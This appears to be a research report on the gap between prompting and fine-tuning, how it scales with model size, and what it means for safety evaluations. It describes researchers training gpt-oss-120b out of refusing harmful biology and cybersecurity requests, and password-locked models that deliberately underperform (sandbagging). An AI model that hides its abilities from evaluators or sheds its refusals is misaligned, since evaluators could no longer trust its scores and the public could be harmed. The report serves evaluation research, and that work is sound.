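| Essay scoring on new rubrics* | 3 points of accuracy, 13 of macro F1 | Zero-shot, score only | Low |
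| Extracting overlapping, conflicting and unique statements | 15 to 28 points of F1 | Best of three prompts, built-in reasoning off | Fairly high |
| Common-sense questions | 3 points | Best of four prompt optimisers | Low, from one model |
| Medical exam questions | Not measured on the same model | None | Low |
| Multi-step search | From −19 to +10 points | Optimised prompts | High that neither method always wins |
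| Competition maths, one attempt* | Up to nearly 30 points | Zero-shot | Medium |
| Coding, one attempt* | Positive, size uncertain | Zero-shot | Low |
| Maths and physics problems in Minerva, 128 attempts* | About −9 points | Zero-shot with a perfect checker | Low |

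## Whether the gap shrinks as models grow

Most of the gaps in the table above come from models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. If larger models need less training to do the same tasks well, fine-tuning would raise their scores by less than the table shows. The best test compares models of several sizes from one family, because they usually share a design and much of their training text. Comparing models from different families would mix the effect of size with the effect of differences in training.

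### TraceEval at three sizes

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *An Execution-Verified Multi-Language Benchmark for Code Semantic Reasoning*, introduced TraceEval, which tests whether a model can read a program and work out which functions call which others when it runs. They had GPT-5.4 turn each of a set of Python, JavaScript and Java files from more than 1,600 open-source projects into a short standalone program. They then ran the programs and recorded every call, so the answer key doesn't depend on anyone's judgement. In one JavaScript program, a function either sorts a list or calls a second function, depending on its input. The input always leads to the sorting, but Claude Opus 4.6 wrongly listed the second function as called.

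The team used LoRA to fine-tune three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, an open model family for programming, on 8,454 programs. The test set had 2,129 programs from other projects. The scores are F1, which combines precision (the share of listed calls that happened) with recall (the share of real calls the model listed).

| Weights | Prompted F1 | Fine-tuned F1 | Gain in points | Gain as a share of the distance to 100 |
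|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 9.5 | 65.1 | 55.6 | 61% |
| 7 billion | 27.1 | 68.4 | 41.3 | 57% |
| 32 billion | 46.6 | 71.2 | 24.6 | 46% |

From the smallest model (1.5 billion parameters) to the largest (32 billion), the gain from fine-tuning fell by more than half in points but by only a quarter as a share of the distance from the prompted score to 100. The two measures differ because the larger model's prompted score was 37.1 points higher, which left it 53.4 points to gain, compared with 90.5 for the smaller model. Its fine-tuned score was only 6.1 points higher. Fine-tuning closed 61% of the distance for the smaller model, and if it had done the same for the larger one, the gain would have been 32.8 points. So about 23 points of the 31-point fall come from the larger model having less room to improve, and about 8 from fine-tuning closing a smaller share of the distance.

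Even those 8 points depend on assuming that a model could score 100. That is possible in principle, because each program makes the same calls every time it runs, but the best of the ten prompted models, Claude Opus 4.6, scored only 72.9. If the practical limit were 80, the shares would be 79%, 78% and 74%, a drop of only 5 points.

### Bookkeeping and reasoning

Li and colleagues think that small models lose most of their points on what they call bookkeeping, such as naming a class where the answer key lists one of its methods. Labelled examples teach these conventions quickly. Larger models already follow more of the conventions, so a larger share of their remaining mistakes comes from misjudging how the code will run. The team doubts that 8,454 programs can teach a model to reason about how code runs.

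The precision and recall figures fit this explanation fairly well. After training, the three models each found between 62.5% and 63.6% of the real calls, while Claude Opus 4.6 found 82% with prompting alone. The larger models did better only because they listed fewer calls that never happened, which raised precision from 67.6% to 75.5% to 80.7%. If training had greatly improved the models' reasoning about code, we might expect the larger ones to find more of the real calls too.

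However, the team examined only Claude's mistakes by hand, so the claim about small models is an inference. Only one of the three kinds of mistake they describe, confusion over class names, is purely about how to write the answer.

*LLM-as-Jev* (2026) reports a similar pattern on other tasks. Fine-tuning raised a model with 0.6 billion weights from 22.2% to 60.5% on Banking77, which has 77 categories of customer message. Scores on knowledge tests such as MMLU, which were not in the training mix, barely moved. A model with 4 billion weights already handled the answer format well and gained mainly in the business areas covered by its training.

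### One prompt for every size

Li and colleagues gave all the prompted models in TraceEval the same prompt, so that prompt tuning would not affect the comparison between models. The prompt contained one worked example and instructions, including one not to explain the answers. But the fine-tuned models had learned to write out their reasoning first, by training on explanations that GPT-5.4 wrote after seeing the correct answers. The gains from fine-tuning therefore include the benefit of chain of thought and whatever the models learned from GPT-5.4.

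Using one prompt could also distort the trend, because better prompts seem to help small models more. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Black-Box Prompt Optimization* (2025) compares the gains from automatic prompt optimisers across model sizes. On SST-5, a test of grading the sentiment of film reviews, accuracy improved by 12% for Qwen2.5 7B, 5.9% for Qwen2.5 72B and 1.1% for DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion weights. On a news-sorting task, the optimised prompt included the phrase "news article", a clue that larger models probably didn't need. If a better prompt would also have helped small models more in TraceEval, the fine-tuning gap would shrink less with size than it does in the table.

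Suppressing chain of thought may have exaggerated how much the gap grows with model size in *S0 Tuning* (2026). The paper describes a method that trains only the starting state of a model's recurrent layers, which carry information forward as it reads, and leaves the weights unchanged. In the Qwen3.5 family, the gain rose from 2.6 points at 0.8 billion weights to 19.0 at 2 billion, 23.6 at 4 billion and 44.0 at 9 billion. But suppressing chain of thought hurt the largest model most. Before training, the 9-billion model scored 32.1%, well below the 4-billion model's 48.8%. If it had started at 48.8% and reached the same final score, its gain would have been 27.3 points.

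The 32-billion-parameter model's prompted score in TraceEval may be too low for the same reason. If so, the gap shrinks faster than the table shows. Nobody has measured which of these two effects is larger.

### Other families and tasks

*Teaching a Language Model to Speak the Language of Tools* (Emanuilov, 2025) reports a much sharper decline. Emanuilov trained three sizes of BgGPT, a Bulgarian family based on Google's Gemma 2, to call functions, which means deciding whether a user's request needs an outside program and, if so, writing the call in an exact format. Fine-tuning raised the 2.6-billion-parameter model's score from 50.0% to 78.75%, the 9-billion model's from 78.33% to 86.67%, and the 27-billion model's from 86.67% to 87.5%. As model size increased, the gain fell from 28.8 points to 8.3 and then 0.8, and the share of errors that fine-tuning removed fell from 58% to 38% and then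 6%.

Much of the task is keeping to a format, and the untrained models often gave wordy or inconsistent replies. A larger model that already follows format instructions well has less to learn from training. But the two larger models scored within a point of each other after training, so the test may have a practical limit near 88%. The largest model would then have had almost nothing left to gain, and its 6% gain would be weak evidence of how well training works at that size.

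In Lawma's comparison without reasoning, fine-tuning removed 67% of errors at 8 billion weights and 58% at 70 billion, a much smaller decline than in the number of points gained.

In *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier*, Christou and Tsoumakas (2026) fine-tuned models to read a sentence with two marked names and state the relation between them, such as that a person attended a school. Moving from Qwen2.5 0.5B to the 3B version, six times the size, raised the fine-tuned F1 by an average of 0.037 (95% interval 0.009 to 0.067). The paper gives no scores for the small models before fine-tuning, so the gap itself is unknown. If prompted scores rise by more than 0.037 over the same range, the gap shrinks in points.

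How much size helped also depended on whether the prompts included solved examples. When Qwen models were trained on a mixture of general and literary text without solved examples in their prompts, the larger model scored 0.798 on general text and the smaller one 0.678. With two solved examples in every training and test prompt, the larger model scored 0.793 and the smaller one 0.810. The two examples thus helped the smaller model about as much as a sixfold increase in size. The team trained each model only once and treats differences below about 0.03 as suggestive.

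The best 0.5-billion-parameter model averaged 0.828 on general text, compared with 0.693 for GPT-5.4. But GPT-5.4 had a minimal zero-shot prompt and no reasoning, so the comparison isn't evidence of how much fine-tuning would add to a large model.

On unfamiliar tasks, a larger model may learn more from training. In *Technical Report* (2025), researchers at Morgan Stanley and Prime Intellect adapted five sizes of Qwen2.5 to Q, a programming language common in finance but rare on the internet. Reinforcement learning significantly improved the larger models but not the smallest (1.5 billion weights), perhaps because that model wrote too few working programs to learn from.

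### Models that can only guess

Raja and Vats (2025), in *Evaluating Generalization and Representation Stability in Small LMs*, found that the gap did not shrink as models grew. They tested three versions of GPT-2, with roughly 80 to 350 million weights, on classifying film reviews as positive or negative. Each model received five labelled reviews, either in its prompt or as training data.

| Model | Prompted | Fine-tuned | Gap in points |
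|---|---|---|---|
| DistilGPT-2 | 48.5% | 82.0% | 33.5 |
| GPT-2 | 49.5% | 85.5% | 36.0 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 53.5% | 87.0% | 33.5 |

Raja and Vats call the gap "approximately constant", but none of their prompted models clearly did better than guessing, which would score about 50%, because the standard error on 200 test reviews is about 3.5 points. While the prompted score stays at chance, the gap changes only with the fine-tuned score. The result also needs repeating, because an accuracy of 82% is surprisingly high for such a small model after training on five reviews, and the study gives only one score for each model and method.

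In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) studied emergence, a pattern in which models score at chance on some tasks until their general ability reaches a certain level and then start to improve. They took copies of the OpenLLaMA models with 3, 7 and 13 billion weights, saved at different stages of the original training. They fine-tuned each copy on a task and compared it with the same copy before fine-tuning, given a few-shot prompt. The fine-tuned copies began to beat chance at a lower level of general ability, and training on more examples lowered that level further.

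To measure general ability, they used pretraining loss, the average penalty −log *p* that a model receives for predicting the next token of ordinary text. A lower loss means better predictions. Copies of different sizes with the same loss scored about the same on the tasks, so the team could use loss in place of size. They described the scores with

score = *B* + *A* × max(*E* − *L*, 0)

where *L* is the model's loss, *B* is roughly the score from guessing, *E* is the loss at which the model starts to improve, and *A* is how quickly it improves after that.

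Suppose that *A* is 50 points per unit of loss, and that the starting point *E* is 2.2 for fine-tuned models and 1.8 for prompted ones. At a loss of 2.2, both models score at chance, so the gap is zero. At 2.0, the fine-tuned model scores 10 points above chance, while the prompted model is still at chance. At 1.8, the gap reaches 20 points, and it stays at 20 below that loss because both models then improve at the same rate. On a real test, the fine-tuned model would eventually approach the maximum score, and the prompted model could then catch up.

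The gap can widen with model size before it narrows. In the OPT experiments with 16 examples, the advantage of training on RTE over prompting, measured on HANS, grew as models increased to 6.7 billion parameters and disappeared by 30 billion.

### Predicting when an ability will appear

Snell and colleagues used fine-tuned small models to predict when larger models would show an ability with prompting alone. They fine-tuned each copy on training sets of different sizes and fitted a curve for the starting point:

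*E*(*D*) = *k* × (log *D*)^*α* + *C*

*D* is the number of training examples, and *k*, *α* and *C* are fitted parameters. Setting *D* to the number of examples in a few-shot prompt then gave the loss at which a prompted model should begin to beat chance. An extra term in the fit allowed for trivial gains from training, such as learning which answer is most common.

They fitted the curve using only the 3-billion-parameter model, whose prompted scores were at or near chance throughout its training, and checked it against the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models. The prediction was within 0.1 of the true loss on all four tasks: MMLU, GSM8K, CommonsenseQA (a test of common sense), and CoLA (judging whether a sentence is grammatical).

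To find out how far ahead the method could predict, the team removed the later copies of the 3-billion-parameter model and predicted again from the earlier ones. On MMLU, the first models to show the ability had used 4.3 times as much computing power as the latest copy that a successful prediction required. The ratio was 3.9 for GSM8K, 2.3 for CoLA and 1.9 for CommonsenseQA.

The predictions could be fragile. When the team left out the three smallest training sets, the error on CommonsenseQA rose from 0.003 to 0.99, nearly ten times the largest error they counted as a success.

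On APPS, a set of hard programming problems, no prompted Llama 2 model solved more than 0.16%. The method predicted that a Llama 2 model would start to succeed at about 325 billion weights, with a range from 250 to 500 billion. Meta released no Llama 2 model of that size, so nobody could check the prediction.

On MMLU, going from no solved examples in the prompt to five did not meaningfully change the point at which the ability appeared, and neither did training a few vectors to go with the input. LoRA moved that point about as far as full fine-tuning did, even with rank-1 matrices. Snell and colleagues note that hundreds or thousands of examples in the prompt might have a larger effect. Part of the shift from fine-tuning may come from practice at choosing a lettered answer, which mattered on MMLU in the earlier experiments with older models. The team leaves open whether fine-tuning brings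 out an ability already present or speeds up its development.

### Soft prompts catch up with fine-tuning

An early result on model size involved soft prompts, the trained vectors that also came close to ordinary fine-tuning on MNLI in the GPT-3 experiments. *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant, 2021) tested them on five sizes of T5, the largest with 11 billion weights, training up to 150 vectors while keeping the model's weights fixed. On SuperGLUE, soft prompts trailed ordinary fine-tuning in smaller models and matched it at 11 billion weights. The largest model did well even with one trained vector (4,096 numbers), while most of the smaller ones needed many more.

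This result compares two kinds of training, since the soft prompts were trained on the whole labelled training set for 30,000 steps. Written prompts still scored far lower, as in GPT-3's few-shot results on SuperGLUE. The two methods also started from slightly different weights, because Lester and colleagues had first trained the models used with soft prompts further on continuing text. Even so, the result suggests that for large models, training the input can work as well as training the weights. Snell and colleagues' finding is consistent with this, because their trained vectors did improve models that had already begun to beat chance.

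### Allowing for ceilings, practice and prompts

Much of the decline in the gap, measured in points, occurs because larger models score closer to the maximum with prompting alone, which leaves fine-tuning less room to raise their scores. Measuring the share of errors that fine-tuning removes corrects for this only if the highest attainable score is known, and it is not known for TraceEval or the Bulgarian test.

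Practice is harder to rule out. Newer models have often trained on material like the test, which reduces what fine-tuning adds, as the comparison of older and newer models showed. Christou and Tsoumakas tested a small and a large model in each of two families. Moving to the larger SmolLM model raised the fine-tuned F1 by 0.132, more than three times the increase for Qwen2.5, but the larger SmolLM model was also from a newer generation with better training data. Even within one generation, a larger model may learn more from the same text and so be more familiar with the task.

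Larger models also tend to use the prompt better. In the experiments with invented languages, Ghosh and colleagues found that larger models learned more from examples in the prompt in most model families, although a medium-sized model did best in a few. Since every model scored almost perfectly after enough fine-tuning, the gap there depended almost entirely on how well each model used its prompt. Better use of the prompt is a real reason for the gap to shrink as models grow, but a poor prompt can hide or exaggerate the effect.

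After these allowances, we can be fairly confident that the gap in points shrinks with model size once a prompted model can do a reasonable part of the task. There is weaker evidence that fine-tuning removes a smaller share of the errors in larger models. That share fell in TraceEval, Lawma and the Bulgarian test, but a practical limit below 100% could explain some or all of the decline in at least two of them. In TraceEval and Lawma, fine-tuning still removed about half of the errors at 32 and 70 billion weights, but only compared with a prompt that had not been tuned for the model. A better test would give every model size in a family the same labelled examples, use them both to search for the best prompt and to train the weights, and compare the results.

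## What is known about the strongest models and safety evaluations

Most same-model comparisons of prompting and fine-tuning use open models with 70 billion weights or fewer. Outsiders can rarely fine-tune the strongest models, and OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning platform. Yet prompted scores can matter most for these models. Developers test whether a new model could help someone build a biological weapon or break into computer networks, and the results influence whether they release it and with what safeguards. If fine-tuning would add 20 points, a prompted score just below the danger level doesn't show that the model is safe.

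OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for safety evaluations, matches testing to the access an attacker would have. According to the passage quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), this could mean fine-tuning a model "if the weights will be released". Under this policy, a developer that keeps its weights private has less reason to fine-tune a model on dangerous tasks, unless it worries that someone will steal the weights. The framework also treats the result of any one round of elicitation as a lower bound on what the model can do.

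### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120b, a reasoning model, in August 2025, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues tried to find out how dangerous an attacker could make it (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). They assumed a skilled attacker with at least a million dollars' worth of computing time. They used reinforcement learning to stop the model refusing harmful requests, then trained it further to score as high as possible in biology or cybersecurity.

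*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* shows the biology scores in charts. A summary on the website Paper Notes lists them as numbers, which are best treated as approximate. The tacit knowledge test covers practical know-how that people rarely write down, and the long-form questions are directly about biological threats. ProtocolQA and TroubleshootingBench test the ability to identify what went wrong in a laboratory procedure.

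| Version | Tacit knowledge | Long-form questions | ProtocolQA | TroubleshootingBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b before the extra training | 68.0 | 0.0 | 26.5 | 23.0 |
| Trained not to refuse | 67.0 | 62.5 | 22.5 | 23.7 |
| Trained not to refuse, with web browsing | 75.4 | 66.9 | 25.6 | 24.6 |
| The same, with biology training | 75.7 | 71.5 | 28.2 | 25.7 |
| OpenAI o3, trained not to refuse, with web browsing | 76.9 | 72.0 | 39.2 | 32.2 |

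Removing refusals made the largest difference. The original model scored zero on the long-form questions because it declined to answer them, and 62.5% once it stopped declining. An evaluator who relied on the zero would have wrongly concluded that the model couldn't answer the questions. Removing refusals did not raise scores by more than a point on the other three tests, which consist mostly of harmless questions.

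Web browsing then added 8.4 points on tacit knowledge and 0.9 to 4.4 on the other tests. Biology training added another 0.3 to 4.6 points, or about 2 on average. This last gain is the study's closest measure of a fine-tuning gap, because the model was already answering the questions and using a browser. But the gain is uncertain. Training added only 2.6 points on ProtocolQA, which has 108 questions, so by Miller's formula the standard error of each score could be as high as 4 points. Wallace and colleagues describe no search for better prompts in biology, though they did try voting over several answers, which didn't improve scores.

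Biology training raised the model's ProtocolQA score from 25.6% to about 28%, while the expert baseline is 54%. A gain of 28 points, which fine-tuning apparently produced in Lawma, would have brought the model level with the experts and could have changed the conclusion.

The training data was not obviously aimed at the wrong skill. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, had advised OpenAI to train on material closer to ProtocolQA. METR's *gpt-oss methodology review* (2025) reports that OpenAI did so by adding examples of procedures with deliberate mistakes. But Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was fairly small and did not fully cover the relevant skills. They also suggest that further training on biology texts, including documents OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data, might have added knowledge that reinforcement learning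 could not.

### Why cybersecurity training added so little

For cybersecurity, the team trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into a program or system to find a hidden string. On a separate set of professional-level challenges, scores rose slightly, but within the margin of error. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) puts the trained model 3 points below o3. In five simulated computer networks, where a model must carry out a whole attack, every model scored zero without help.

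Wallace and colleagues give several reasons for the small effect. The model never refused the cybersecurity tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. It had a browser but didn't try to use it in 74% of attempts, and browsing helped it make progress in only 4%. Most failures came from general weaknesses in long tasks, such as managing time poorly or giving up too early. The model had already had extensive reinforcement learning on similar tasks, so the team was not surprised that a little more training made little difference. The result is also what we would expect if the gap between fine-tuning and prompting reflects how unfamiliar the model is with a task.

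OpenAI's scoring may also understate the benefit of training. A challenge counted as solved if the model succeeded at least once in 12 attempts. Yue and colleagues found that the advantage of reinforcement learning shrinks as the number of attempts grows, so training might have raised a single-attempt score more. But the 12-attempt measure is reasonable for these puzzles, because finding the hidden string proves that an attempt worked.

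The team also tried supervised fine-tuning on a stronger model's successful attempts and, separately, having the model propose several next steps and pick the best. Neither method added more than 4 points. The model's tools were still fairly basic, and Wallace and colleagues cite other research in which a program that divides the work among several agents improved results.

How much fine-tuning improves on prompting depends on the task, even for a single large model. Fine-tuning gpt-oss-120b produced small gains in biology and cybersecurity, but on the search task that Zhang, Chen and Stadie used, it raised the score well above what an optimised prompt achieved.

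OpenAI did not fine-tune the model for AI research, the third kind of risk its framework tracks. Wallace and colleagues argue that the released model probably already performs close to its best there, because its main training included many software and research problems. That is plausible, but their experiments tested this kind of assumption only in the other two areas.

METR's outside review matters because OpenAI had an interest in finding that its model was safe to release. METR made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI adopted nine. METR judged that OpenAI had at least partly addressed all six of the most urgent ones. It could not check how far the model was from OpenAI's danger level in biology, because OpenAI did not disclose the thresholds it said it had set in advance. METR also worked under a nondisclosure agreement that gave OpenAI the right to approve its published review, although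 METR says this did not change its conclusions.

### Models trained to hide an ability

Nobody knows the highest score gpt-oss-120b could have reached, so a small gain might mean that the model had little ability left to show or that the training failed to bring it out. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) avoided this uncertainty by using models in which the researchers had deliberately hidden abilities.

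They trained models with about 7 billion weights to answer as well as they could when the prompt contained a password, and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. The default password was "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!" The score with the password showed the model's real ability, so the team knew how large the gap was before trying to close it. They then fine-tuned the locked models without using the password and measured how much of the ability came back.

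On programming and maths problems, training on a single correct solution often restored most of the hidden ability, and training on 512 solutions was not much better than training on four. MMLU, a multiple-choice test, required a few hundred examples. The researchers suggest that a complete solution gives the model more information than a single letter and is harder to memorise. A solved example in the prompt had not restored the model's MMLU performance, because the team had trained it to answer badly even after seeing one.

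Training on one kind of problem also restored abilities on others. When a model's maths and programming abilities were both hidden, training on examples from one could restore the other, even if each had its own password. An evaluator may therefore not need examples of every dangerous task to discover that a model is underperforming, at least when its abilities are hidden in this simple way.

Fine-tuning worked less well when the examples were poor. Greenblatt and colleagues trained the locked models on answers from Llama 7B, a weaker model that was often wrong. The locked models ended up better than Llama 7B but usually well short of their hidden ability, and more examples did not help. Real evaluations could have the same problem. In 2024 Anthropic tested Claude 3 for dangerous abilities by fine-tuning it on examples from an earlier version of Claude, and Greenblatt and colleagues think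 this weakens the conclusions that can be drawn from the test. Good examples may not exist for abilities that no person or other model can demonstrate.

Training on accurate examples can still fail if the model can't imitate them well. In one task, the model had to explain the mistake in a piece of code. Training the locked model on the reference explanations left its score far below its score with the password, but training it on explanations from the strong model it had learned to copy restored almost all of the lost performance.

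Reinforcement learning also restored most of the hidden ability in programming and in explaining mistakes, but only if the locked model already succeeded sometimes. In maths, a model imitating a very weak one rarely found a right answer, and the training helped less. A model that had learned to produce random text never recovered. Training the model on a few mediocre answers first often helped, because it gave reinforcement learning a better starting point.

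Locks added by fine-tuning may be unusually easy to undo. On two of the four main tasks, even training on the weak model's own answers slightly raised scores. To test a deeper lock, the team trained very small models from the start to hide an ability, using an artificial task of applying a series of functions to numbers. Unlocking these models took two to four times as many examples, though still a small number.

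### Why these results say little about how common hidden ability is

The password experiments measure how well fine-tuning recovers an ability that researchers know is there. They don't show how many models have a large hidden ability, because the researchers put the ability in every model they tested. Greenblatt and colleagues chose this method partly because only a few naturally occurring cases were known.

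Ability may also be harder to recover when a model underperforms naturally. The locked models had learned to do the task well when given the password, whereas an ordinary model may have the necessary knowledge without ever having learned to apply it to that task. The researchers think their results are less informative about accidental failures of prompting than about deliberate underperformance, which they call sandbagging. They also did not model a developer who tries to make a model resist further training.

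By design, the right prompt closes the gap completely in these experiments, but it is hard to find because a prompt writer has no reason to try that particular sentence. The experiments show that a model can score badly on several reasonable prompts and still do well after fine-tuning on a few examples. The team did not test how well a prompt optimiser would do or try to build locks that would resist clever prompting, so the experiments don't show that fine-tuning beats best-effort prompting at finding hidden abilities.

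### Later training and better scaffolding for agents

Many safety tests involve agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps using a harness, or scaffold. METR (2024) measured how much GPT-4 agents improved through OpenAI's later training and through better scaffolds. The 195 tasks included programming, fixing servers and answering difficult questions.

With METR's simplest scaffold, the original GPT-4 base model succeeded on 5% of the tasks. The June 2023 version, which OpenAI had trained to follow instructions and use tools, succeeded on 30%. METR reports the difference as 26 points before rounding, about as much as its best agent gained by switching from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4. METR then improved the prompts and tools, and had the model propose eight actions at each step and take the one a trained copy of the model rated highest. These changes raised the success rate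 to 38%, but the 8-point gain was not statistically significant.

OpenAI's training was general and did not target these tasks, so the 26 points are not a fine-tuning gap in the sense used so far. METR also spent only a day or two on the base model's prompt and says that a better one would probably have reduced the difference. METR's later improvements combined prompting with some training, since the copy that rated the actions was trained on 8,947 human judgements. The result is mainly a reason not to judge a model's danger from its base version. It is also tentative evidence that a competently trained model is harder to improve, which fits the small gains from extra training on gpt-oss.

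METR lists reasons the remaining potential might be larger. It could train GPT-4 only through OpenAI's limited fine-tuning service, and it never trained the model to copy people's actions on such tasks. The tasks were also not selected for being dangerous, and OpenAI may have trained the model less thoroughly on dangerous tasks than on everyday ones.

The choice of scaffold still affects newer models' scores. In *Cyber Model Arena*, a benchmark from the security company Wiz, Claude Sonnet 5 scored 42% with the ADK React scaffold and 59.3% with Anthropic's own, Claude Code, with no change to its weights. A comparison that used only ADK React would have understated the prompted score by at least 17 points. Models can also fail in their developer's own scaffold. In METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 sometimes spent most of a Claude Code attempt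 running a script that didn't print its results, so it learned nothing from them. METR gave the model 8 million tokens per attempt with each scaffold and notes that Claude Code may have needed more.

Some evaluators try several scaffolds and keep the best result. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports the success rate of whichever scaffold did best. This is closer to best-effort prompting than using a single default scaffold, but it doesn't measure how much training on similar tasks would raise the score.

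### How much elicitation is enough

Shah and colleagues see no clear point at which an evaluator has done enough elicitation, because "there will always be some way of improving the model's capability". They think that trying harder than any likely attacker would is probably too cautious and a poor use of effort, and they leave the right amount as an open question.

METR's example protocol for evaluations recommends adding a safety margin to the measured score, to allow for later improvements by the developer or by someone who steals the weights. The size of the margin has to come from experiments like those above, but their results range from about 2 points for biology training on gpt-oss to more than 60 when refusals hide an ability. A margin based on one of these results could be far too small or too large for another model and task.

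*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) calls the science of evaluating frontier models "nascent" and lists more reliable ways of eliciting harmful abilities as a research priority. It also warns that sharing methods for eliciting more dangerous abilities could be sensitive. Developers who run the most informative experiments may therefore have good reason to withhold the details.

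### Published pairs for recent models

Few published studies give prompted and fine-tuned results for the same large, recent model. The table lists the comparisons from this report that involve models released in 2025. It leaves out the effect of removing refusals.

| Model | Task | Prompted baseline | What training added |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | Four biology tests | Refusals removed, with web browsing | About 2 points on average |
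| gpt-oss-120b | Professional capture-the-flag challenges | Standard tools, 12 attempts | A slight gain within the margin of error |
| gpt-oss-120b | Search | Optimised prompt | 14.6 points |
| GPT-4.1 | Extracting records from business documents | Optimised prompt | 2.7 points |
| DeepSeek-v3.1 | Three maths tests | Optimised prompt | Very roughly 3 to 6 points |

These gains are mostly smaller than the 15 to 50 points common in experiments on smaller models, but model size may not be the reason, because the tasks and baselines also differ. Three of the five rows use optimised prompts as the baseline, while many of the largest gaps for small models came from comparisons with simple prompts. None of the rows involves sorting text by an unfamiliar convention, where the gaps have been largest and where even GPT-5.6 Sol struggled.

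Results for gpt-oss-safeguard suggest that training can still help a large model apply written rules. OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss-safeguard from gpt-oss to read a content policy in its prompt and decide whether a text breaks it. In OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard*, the models had to apply several policies at once, and an answer counted as correct only if every label was right. The fine-tuned models beat both the original gpt-oss models and the larger gpt-5-thinking. All the models received the same policies, so the gain must come from more than knowing what the rules say, though a better prompt might have narrowed the gap.

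Developers who fine-tune a model for a specialised use must also decide when to repeat its safety tests. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* relies on the earlier worst-case study of gpt-oss because the new training added no biology or cybersecurity data. That is reasonable if the fine-tuning in that study came close to the model's limit, since ordinary fine-tuning should then produce nothing more dangerous. If it fell well short, the same uncertainty applies to the new models.

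Some results for closed models exist but are not public. OpenAI first tried its worst-case training on the closed model o4-mini and showed METR and other reviewers preliminary results and records of the model's attempts. The published paper includes only a version of o4-mini trained to remove refusals, as a comparison for gpt-oss. A full set of scores would have been rare evidence of how much task training improves a closed reasoning model's performance on dangerous tasks.
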